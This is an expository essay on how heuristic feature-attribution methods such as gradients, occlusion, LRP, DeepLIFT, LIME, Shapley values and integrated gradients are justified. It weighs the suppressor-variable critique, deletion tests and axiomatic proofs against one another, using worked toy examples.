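# The justification of heuristic interpretability and attribution methods

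## What heuristic attribution methods compute, and what a justification would have to show

An attribution method gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score meant to measure how much that feature mattered to a particular output. Engineers use these scores to check what a model relies on, and scientists use them to learn about the source of the training data, such as a genome or a brain. Most of the popular methods caught on because they seemed sensible and produced plausible pictures, without a proof that their scores can be used to answer any stated question, so it is unclear what anyone may conclude from them.

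Here, a model is a function f that turns a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, into an output f(x). The features might be pixel brightnesses, the letters of a DNA sequence encoded as numbers, or a patient's age and blood pressure. The output might be a score for the label "boat" or a predicted risk of death. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until f(x) comes close to the right answer on a large set of examples. In a neural network, the weights connect layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs plus a constant, the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

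Reading the weights of a trained network helps very little when there are millions of them. An attribution method instead gives each feature a single score Rᵢ, for one input and one output. For images, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture. The scores are a post-hoc explanation, meaning that the method computes them after training and does not change the model.

### The rules

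The simplest rule is the gradient, Rᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argued for it by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. They wrote that one can expect the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object. For evidence, they turned the gradient maps into bounding boxes and entered an object-localisation contest. Their network, which had learned from image labels alone, had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This is respectable evidence that the maps carry information about where objects are, but only indirect evidence about what the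 network depends on. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents a high-gradient pixel as one the network is "looking at".

Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by the feature's value: Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and observes that it gives much better-looking maps. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) cautions that some of the extra sharpness may come from the photograph itself.

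They also give an example in which multiplying the gradient by the input reverses the ranking. Suppose a linear model predicts your capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, and you hold $100,000 of the first and $1,000 of the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks first. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, which puts the first investment ahead. You would use the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar, and the product to see how much each investment contributes to the predicted $115,000.

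Occlusion measures a feature's effect without computing gradients. It replaces the feature with a neutral value, runs the model again, and takes the difference: Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced). Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left its ball visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". From cases like this they concluded that the network locates the object rather than relying only on the surrounding context. The maps depend on the size of the square, though, and those of Ancona and colleagues focused on the main subject only when the squares were larger.

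Geneticists use the same idea and call it in-silico mutagenesis. Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*. They replace each DNA letter with each of the three alternatives and score the position by the largest resulting fall in the prediction. This takes 435 extra runs of the model for each of their 145-letter sequences.

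Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts at the output with a total "relevance" equal to f(x) and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit shares out what it received in proportion to what the units below contributed to its total:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activity of the lower unit, wᵢⱼ is the weight from it to unit j, and zⱼ is the whole input to unit j, including the bias. The ε-rule is named for the tiny constant ε, which keeps the denominator away from zero. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare the principle to current in a circuit, where what enters a node must leave it. There are other LRP rules, and the choice among them depends partly on what works. If two standard rules give unsatisfactory heatmaps, Montavon and colleagues advise trying more and keeping whichever scores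 best on a deletion test (described below). Ancona and colleagues show that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the ε-rule gives exactly gradient times input, so it is less novel than it looks.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which compares an input with a baseline, called the reference in the paper. DeepLIFT runs both inputs through the network and measures the difference in each unit's activity. At each nonlinearity, it uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input, whereas a gradient would use the slope at a single point. Multiplying these ratios back through the layers gives a multiplier for each feature, and the feature's score is that multiplier times its difference from the baseline. The scores add up to f(x) minus f(baseline). The user chooses the baseline,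 such as all zeros for handwritten digits on a black background or shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input and runs the network on them. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to the network's outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original input, and reports the simple model's coefficients.

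### One small network, several answers

Take a network with a single feature and a single ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives this example. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2. At 0, the ReLU outputs 1, so f(0) = 0. At 2, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so f(2) = 1. The function's output rises from 0 to 1 when only x changes.

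The function f rises until x reaches 1 and is flat after that, so the gradient at 2 is 0, and so is gradient times input. For DeepLIFT, the ReLU's input falls by 2 (from 1 to −1) and its output falls by 1, so the ratio is 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the multiplier for x is also 1/2. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT as a method that deals with this problem, but LRP's ε-rule doesn't. At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so all the relevance goes to the bias and x gets 0.

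With a second feature, the function becomes f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where both features are 1 and both baselines are 0. Either feature alone brings the output to 1, so removing just one changes nothing, and occlusion now also gives zero for both. Shrikumar and colleagues use this kind of case to motivate DeepLIFT.

| Method | One feature, x = 2 | Two features, both 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 and 0 |
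| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion (replace with 0) | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT (baseline 0) | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

This problem can also arise in real data. Movva and colleagues chose DeepLIFT over in-silico mutagenesis partly because regulatory DNA can contain two neighbouring patterns when the cell needs only one. An accurate model would then make the same prediction if either pattern alone were mutated, so mutagenesis would miss both.

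The gradient's score of 0 correctly describes how f responds to small changes near x = 2, and DeepLIFT's score of 1 correctly describes how f changes as x goes from 0 to 2. If the baseline is moved to 1.5, where f is already 1, DeepLIFT also gives 0. Both rules are sensible, and we can't choose between them until we define what it means for an input to have "mattered".

### What makes a method heuristic

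A heuristic method is one that people adopt because it seems sensible or works in examples, without a formal ground. A formal ground is a stated problem and a proof that the method's output solves it under stated conditions.

By this definition, a method can be exact and still be heuristic. The gradient is a derivative, which software computes correctly, but the step from "large derivative" to "important pixel" is heuristic. Simonyan and colleagues stated a goal, to rank pixels by their influence on the class score, but they gave no definition of influence apart from the quantity they computed. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about the field in general. They argue that when the algorithm serves as the definition of importance, the method defines the problem it solves. LIME is one of their examples. Its inventors describe a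 doctor who sees "sneeze" and "headache" highlighted as reasons for a flu prediction and can then judge whether to trust it, but they don't define which symptoms LIME should highlight.

DeepLIFT has slightly more justification, since its scores must add up to the change in output, but many different scores meet that requirement. In the two-feature network, where the output changes by 1, the scores could be 1/2 and 1/2, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2.

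A formal justification, by contrast, consists of a problem, a condition and a proof that the method solves the problem under that condition. One such problem is to find scores such that removing any group of features, whatever its size, changes the output by exactly the sum of that group's scores. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, the ε-rule, DeepLIFT and occlusion all solve this problem if the model behaves linearly, and that none of them does otherwise. In the linear case, the four methods also give identical scores. The condition nearly held for a very shallow text classifier that they tested, but it fails for most networks that people want explained.

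### Two kinds of claim

The justification an attribution method needs depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, and two kinds of conclusion are easy to confuse.

A claim about the model concerns what a trained network computes or depends on. Montavon and colleagues recount a case in which heatmaps showed that an older type of image classifier recognised horses largely by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. "This classifier relies on the tag" is a claim about the model, and researchers can check it by erasing the tag and running the classifier again, without knowing anything about horses.

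A claim about the phenomenon is a claim about the part of the world that produced the data. Movva and colleagues trained a network to predict how strongly short pieces of DNA switch on a gene in human cells, then used DeepLIFT to score how much each letter contributed to its predictions. In one strongly activating sequence, the high scores fell on three places where a separate algorithm locates binding sites for transcription factors, the proteins that attach to DNA and regulate genes. "A protein binds here and raises the gene's activity" is a claim about the cell, and it could be false even if DeepLIFT described the network perfectly, because a perfect description would include the network's mistakes. On held-out DNA, the network's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the measurements, though this was fairly good given that repeat runs of the experiment correlated at about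 0.40.

Even when a model is accurate, changing an input can change its prediction without changing the real outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a medical condition that causes a symptom. Changing the symptom changes the model's diagnosis, but the patient still has the condition.

### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. The usual way to measure it is a deletion test, often called "pixel-flipping" for images. In the version Montavon and colleagues describe, one records the model's output, removes the feature with the highest score, records the output again, and repeats until no features remain. One then plots the outputs and takes the area under the curve. A small area means that the output fell quickly, which suggests that the method ranked the right features first. In their demonstration on handwritten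 digits, they removed 4-by-4-pixel patches by blacking them out.

Testing an attribution by deleting the top-ranked features is reasonable but has several known problems. Removing a feature means replacing it with something else, and an image full of black patches may be unlike anything in the training set. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output might then fall because the input is strange, however important the missing pixels were. The result can also depend on how many pixels are deleted. Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with integrated gradients on an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. Deleting occlusion's top pixels changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had changed it more.

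Occlusion also has an advantage in this test because its scores are the results of single deletions. If the test uses the same replacement value, no other method can beat occlusion on the first step. Similarly, anyone who has used pixel-flipping to choose an LRP rule can't then cite a good pixel-flipping score as independent support for that rule. The test can't distinguish between attributions in the two-feature example. Removing either feature first leaves the output at 1, and removing the other then drops it to 0, so the curve is the same for every possible set of scores.

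Even a convincing result would support only a claim about the model. A suppressor variable is a feature that is unrelated to the target but helps the model subtract noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues show that deleting one makes predictions worse, so a method that highlights it will look faithful. A biologist using that method to study a disease would be wrong to take the feature for a cause.

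Researchers have offered five main grounds for trusting a method's output:

- A prior definition of correctness: someone states what the right scores would be, then builds a method to find them.
- Axioms: the method provably has properties that any acceptable attribution should have.
- Theory supplied later: a proof found after the method came into use shows what problem it had been solving.
- Tests with known answers: the method recovers features that the experimenters planted, and finds nothing in a network where there is nothing to find.
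- A record of reliability: conclusions drawn with the method have held up often enough when someone checked them independently.

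## The argument for defining a correct explanation first

Haufe and colleagues think that researchers should decide what makes an explanation correct before they build a method to produce one. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People use attributions to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to decide what to change in the world, such as a patient's medication.
2. For all of these purposes, they take a high score to mean that the feature has some statistical connection to the target, which is the quantity the model predicts.
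3. The popular methods also give high scores to features that have no connection to the target.
4. So a high score can't support those uses on its own.
5. The usual checks don't catch the error, because none of them starts from a definition of a correct score.
6. Researchers should therefore find out what users need to know and turn that into a formal problem. Only then should they design a method, analyse it, and test it.

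A two-feature example is enough to show that popular methods assign scores to irrelevant features. Most of the disagreement is about whether people always read a high score as a sign of a statistical connection, which is harder to show.

### An uninformative feature with the larger weight

Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, so knowing someone's age alone doesn't help predict whether they have it. But normal blood pressure depends on age, so a reading that is normal for an old person can be a sign of the disease in a young one. A good model will use age to correct for this, which makes age a suppressor variable.

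Their Example A reduces the situation to two lines. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

X₁ = Y + H₁
X₂ = H₂

Here H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. The noise is independent of Y, so predicting Y from X₂ alone is no better than chance.

However, X₂ does help to estimate the noise in X₁. The best guess of H₁ from H₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)·H₂, where the factor in brackets is the ordinary regression slope. Subtracting that guess from X₁ gives

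X₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)·X₂ = Y + leftover noise

The leftover noise has variance s₁²(1 − c²), which is smaller than the original s₁² unless c is zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show that the best possible classifier uses exactly this combination. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, they are

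w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c·s₁/s₂ is about 1.01, and the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The feature that carries no information about Y has the larger weight in absolute value, and Wilming and colleagues point out that other settings make it more than twice as large. This isn't a fault in the model, since a classifier that uses X₁ alone is right about 87% of the time, and one that uses both features about 97%.

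### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn their second step into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it gives a non-zero score is statistically associated with the target. The underlying definition of importance comes from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). The property only rules out false positives, so a method that gave every feature a score of zero would have it. Haufe and colleagues therefore call it necessary but not sufficient.

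Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the error grows.

| Method | Score for X₁ | Score for X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT, occlusion, integrated gradients (baseline 0) | 0.70·x₁ | −0.71·x₂ |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Deletion test (rise in squared error) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
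| Activation pattern (explained below) | above 0 | 0 |

LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient here, so LIME fails too. Wilming and colleagues also derive non-zero scores for X₂ under most versions of Shapley values and under partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision, also change X₂.

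No method that uses only the model can get this right in general. In a second dataset, the noise in the two features could be independent and X₂ could be good evidence about Y, yet the best weights could again be 0.70 and −0.71. The trained model would be the same function in both cases, so a method that uses only the model would have to give X₂ the same score in both, although X₂ is evidence about Y only in the second dataset. The methods that Wilming and colleagues found to give X₂ a score of zero all use the correlations in the training data.

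Deletion tests have the same flaw. Removing X₂ from the model raises the squared error by α²c²s₁², from about 0.23 to 0.48, so a method that highlights X₂ will look faithful. Deletion tests can't reveal the mistake because they measure importance much as occlusion does. They do rank X₁ well above X₂, which the gradient doesn't.

Expert judgement isn't a safe replacement. Haufe and colleagues note that an expert may reject a correct explanation because it involves a pattern nobody knew about. An expert who repeatedly sees a suppressor highlighted may also come to believe that it carries information about the disease.

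This proves that the error can happen, but not how often it does. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* concedes that the extent of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs a lot between fields. It recommends that users run simulations with realistic data from their own field. A geneticist can't tell from Example A whether suppressors have spoiled a particular genomic analysis, only that the attribution wouldn't reveal it.

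### Brain decoders and activation patterns

The argument began in neuroimaging. A brain decoder is a model that predicts something about a person, such as what they are looking at, from recordings of their brain. Researchers commonly mapped a linear decoder's weights onto the brain and took large weights as a sign of where the relevant activity was. In 2014 Haufe and colleagues used small examples like the one above to show that this reading can be badly wrong. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give a medical example. A model might predict epilepsy from seizure activity in one region while using a probe in an unaffected region to subtract noise, and common explanation methods may then highlight both regions. In *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues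 (2017) say that weak signals and the very large number of measurements also make such maps hard to read.

The 2014 paper offered a remedy along with the criticism. A decoder's weights describe how to get the signal out of the recordings. A neuroscientist usually wants to know the reverse, namely how strongly the signal shows up in each recording. So the remedy is to fit each feature as a multiple of the decoder's output plus noise. For a decoder with one output, the multiple for feature j is

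aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

These numbers make up the activation pattern. In Example A, the output is proportional to Y plus the leftover noise. X₂ is uncorrelated with Y, and it's uncorrelated with the leftover noise because a regression removes everything X₂ could predict. So X₂'s score is exactly zero.

Neuroscientists have adopted the method. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applied it to a speech decoder to determine which cortical areas contributed to its decisions. Strictly, the pattern doesn't show this, because an area to which the decoder gives zero weight will still get a nonzero score if its activity correlates with the output. The pattern shows where the decoded signal appears in the recordings. This is a different question, though it may well be the more interesting one. The review *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive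 Electrophysiology* describes the right way to interpret such weights as "actively debated".

The formula above applies only to linear models. According to Haufe and colleagues, PatternGAM extends the idea to models that add up one curve per feature. Gjølbye and colleagues introduced PatternLocal, which extends it to arbitrary models, one input at a time. PatternLocal first uses LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near the input. It then takes real training examples, weights those near the input more heavily, and computes how each feature varies with the linear model's output.

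Gjølbye and colleagues demonstrate it on three features built from independent noise sources s₁, s₂ and d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁·s₂, so a good classifier uses x₃ to remove d from the other two features. The gradient and LIME give x₃ a substantial score, and PatternLocal gives it almost none. But the proof that the score is exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when only nearby examples are used. In a very small neighbourhood, PatternLocal's scores become proportional to the linear model's weights, so the correction disappears.

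This example also exposes a problem with the statistical association property. Whatever the value of x₁, s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so x₁ alone carries no information about the label, and neither does x₂. Taken literally, the property rules out a non-zero score for either feature, although the two together are informative. PatternLocal sensibly gives them non-zero scores, but this violates the property that motivated the method. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that cases with interactions need a better one. The gap is awkward because Haufe and colleagues say scientists hope to use these tools to find unknown interactions between genes.

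The experimental results for PatternLocal are mixed. It beat the other attribution methods on synthetic images where the label depended on combinations of shapes, or where the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and spatially correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the network at all, matched or beat it. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested brain scans with artificial lesions. They measured how far the scores would have to move to match the true lesions, so lower is better. PatternLocal's figure was 0.166, against 0.101 for integrated gradients and 0.131 for the better edge filter. When they counted only regions with scores above 0.9, PatternLocal had the lowest figure, 0.102, but about 83% of its remaining score still lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients (a figure that varied greatly between images). They had also tuned the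 methods' settings against the correct answers on separate images, which can't be done for real scans when the correct answers are unknown.

### The model does use X₂

A natural objection is that the model uses X₂, and an attribution should describe the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) developed this position, which is still the best reply to the 2026 version of Haufe and colleagues' argument.

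Chen and colleagues study Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging the effect of learning each feature over every possible order. Calculating them requires a rule for filling in the features that haven't been learned yet. The interventional rule draws their values without regard to the known features, while the observational rule draws values that normally occur with the known ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the interventional rule is true to the model, the observational rule is true to the data, and the right choice depends on what you want to find out.

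In one experiment, a linear model was trained to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional Shapley value of zero, but its observational Shapley value was nonzero because it correlates with features the model uses.

Two further experiments relate this to the purposes an explanation might serve. In the first, the model predicted whether loan applicants would default. Chen and colleagues changed each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one after another, and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the effect of the change they made. The experiment therefore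 illustrates what the score means more than it tests the score.

Either observational or interventional values could have done better in the second experiment. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. However, when they switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, interventional values did about equally well. Calculating them took seconds, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

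Being "true to the data" in this sense still doesn't give a method the statistical association property. Wilming and colleagues found a nonzero observational Shapley value for X₂ in Example A. Once you know X₁, learning X₂ changes what you expect the model to output, so X₂ gets credit. The observational rule can help with groups of correlated, informative features, but it can still give credit to suppressors.

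Applied work has not settled which of the two rules to use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy and runs its test for unequal treatment under each rule.

The objection works for uses that raise questions only about the model. An engineer who wants to know which inputs a system needs should keep X₂, since dropping it lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. A loan applicant who wants a different decision needs to know which entries the bank's model responds to, even if changing them wouldn't make her any more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues accept both uses.

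It doesn't justify a biologist using these methods to find the cause of a disease, or a doctor using them to choose a treatment. It also doesn't justify the use described in the LIME paper, where a doctor looks at the highlighted symptoms to decide whether to trust a prediction. That doctor is judging the model by what she knows about the disease. If the method highlights age for a disease unrelated to age, she may reject a model that is working as it should.

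Audits for discrimination are harder to classify. In Haufe and colleagues' Example B, X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y. The best model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y. Suppose X₂ is a protected attribute. An auditor who finds a weight of 1 on it will suspect discrimination, but the model's output is independent of the attribute, because the model adds X₂ only to cancel its effect on X₁. Editing X₂ in the data file changes the prediction, but if X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes with it and the prediction stays the same. The objection relies on the word "uses", and whether the model uses the attribute depends on which kind of change you mean.

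### Scores as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, reach a similar position without using suppressor variables. They count an attribution as a statistic because it summarises a complicated function in a short list of numbers, much as a mean summarises a dataset in one. They say a statistic has an interpretation if it makes some intuitive idea precise and the relation between the two is clear. People misinterpret even statistics that meet this standard. Scientists regularly take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, when it is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues expect worse misinterpretation of a statistic that never had a clear meaning.

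One way to argue that a formal definition captures an intuitive idea is to show that several independent attempts to define it agree. Mathematicians did this for "computable" by showing that three very different definitions were equivalent. Attribution methods are all meant to measure which features are important, but they give very different answers, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that they can't all be formalising the same idea.

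That seems right, but some heuristic methods may still have a good interpretation that nobody has written down. In the investment example from the previous section, the gradient and gradient times input ranked the two investments in opposite orders, and each was the correct answer to a clear question.

Bordt and colleagues say that counterfactual explanations do have a definition of correctness, since they answer what would have to change to get a different prediction. In Example A, the smallest change that produces a different prediction changes X₂ slightly more than X₁. This answer is correct for someone who wants to flip the model's decision but useless to someone who wants to change Y, so a definition helps only if it fits the question being asked.

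Bordt and colleagues also disagree with Haufe and colleagues, who want to make tests on artificial data with known answers a standard step. Bordt and colleagues find such tests useful for studying how a method behaves, but doubt that they can supply an interpretation. They argue that nobody would test the mean against the median on representative datasets, because we already understand what each one measures. The two positions are compatible if a correct explanation is defined first, since a test has no correct answer without that definition.

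### How often researchers define what they are looking for

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the field works this way. They collected 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study.

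The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. At that error rate, the true share of papers with definitions could easily be half or double the reported 11%. Only a much larger error would close the gap with the 77%.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods:

- About 71% had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 different techniques.
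- About 53% chose a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it.
- About 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.
- About 59% wanted to understand patterns in their data.

The last figure supports Haufe and colleagues' second step. These users, 20 of the 34, wanted to learn about the data, not just the model, so the reply that the model does use X₂ wouldn't help them. But 44% of respondents said the methods had helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that people sometimes like explanations they have misunderstood.

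They conclude that the field should put foundations ahead of new methods, though they don't ask anyone to stop developing methods. They accept an informal problem statement, without mathematics, as long as it specifies what the method explains and to whom. They mainly criticize methods that claim to be useful to such an audience, and are less critical of research on the internals of networks for its own sake.

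Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning also came before its theory, and that explanation methods may develop in the same way. Engineers found architectures and training procedures that worked, and theorists are still trying to explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues think explanation methods are unlikely to follow this path, because deep learning engineers could measure whether predictions became more accurate, and so could tell a good idea from a bad one without a theory. Explanation methods have no comparable measure, and building more of them would probably add to the confusion.

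This is a good answer, but if deep learning could progress without a theory because its results were easy to check, then so could a heuristic attribution method, wherever something outside the method shows whether its results are right. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal commentary on the paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes for something like ImageNet, the image-classification contest that computer vision researchers accepted as their measure of progress. He thinks the field must first agree on its goals. He isn't sure whether it has so far made any quantifiable claims about models that held up.

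## What axioms and proofs guarantee

Two popular attribution methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, come with proofs. For each, supporters list properties that any good attribution should have, called axioms, and argue that no other method has them all. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, turned to axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that would reliably evaluate an attribution method. When a test gave a strange result, they couldn't tell whether the method, the network, or the test's artificial inputs had caused it. A proof avoids that problem, but it guarantees only that the method satisfies the axioms.

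### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the players who ran it up. For a model with n features, let v(S) stand for the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. This v is the value function. Feature i's score is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The first is the fraction of all n! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change that feature i makes when the features join one at a time in random order.

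In the two-feature network from the first section, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so each scores 1/2.

For a given v, the Shapley value is the only formula with these four properties:

- Completeness (or efficiency): the scores add up to the output minus the output when no features are known.
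- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.
- Linearity: if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a version of this result for attribution and named the scores SHAP. They considered methods, including LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT, that approximate a prediction by a constant plus one score for each feature present. They proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, and a missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. The proof takes the value function as given, so it leaves open which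 one to use, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

The theorem did have a practical use, which was to repair LIME. LIME's inventors chose the weights of its altered copies heuristically. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that turn LIME's coefficients into Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of the n features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. These weights are largest for copies that keep almost all of the features or almost none, whereas LIME favours copies close to the input. An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets of features, so for more than a few features people estimate the scores from a sample.

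### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

In the two-feature network, both gradients are 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each feature again scores 1/2.

The method has all four properties listed above, and Sundararajan and colleagues used two more axioms to rule out other methods. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ only in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this wherever the function has flattened out. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. LRP and DeepLIFT fail this because their scores can depend on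 how the network arranges its calculation.

Implementation invariance imposes the limitation from the previous section, because two datasets that lead to the same function get the same scores unless the baseline carries some information about the data.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output rises only after both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". Their main practical argument for integrated gradients is that it takes less computation, needing 20 to 300 gradient calculations,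 while the Shapley value averages over 10,000! orderings of the pixels in a 100-by-100 image.

### The uniqueness proof that failed

The original argument that integrated gradients is special had two steps. First, only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. Second, the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only single path that preserves symmetry. The Shapley value instead averages over n! paths, each of which changes one feature at a time. Later authors found counterexamples to both steps.

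Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first error to the use of a theorem borrowed from economics. The theorem was about sharing costs, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise when an input increases, so negative scores must be allowed. Without the ban on negative shares, the theorem no longer excludes paths that double back.

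A small example shows why such paths are a problem. Suppose f = x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and the path goes once anticlockwise around the unit square, then along the bottom and up the right-hand side. The scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as they should, and the method satisfies all four axioms in the first step. But raising x₁ never lowers the output in the square, so a negative score for x₁ makes no sense.

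Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no score may be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. Every method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy is an average over paths that never double back. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave several sets of axioms that do single out the straight line. One set includes both symmetry and the requirement that changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the scores unchanged.

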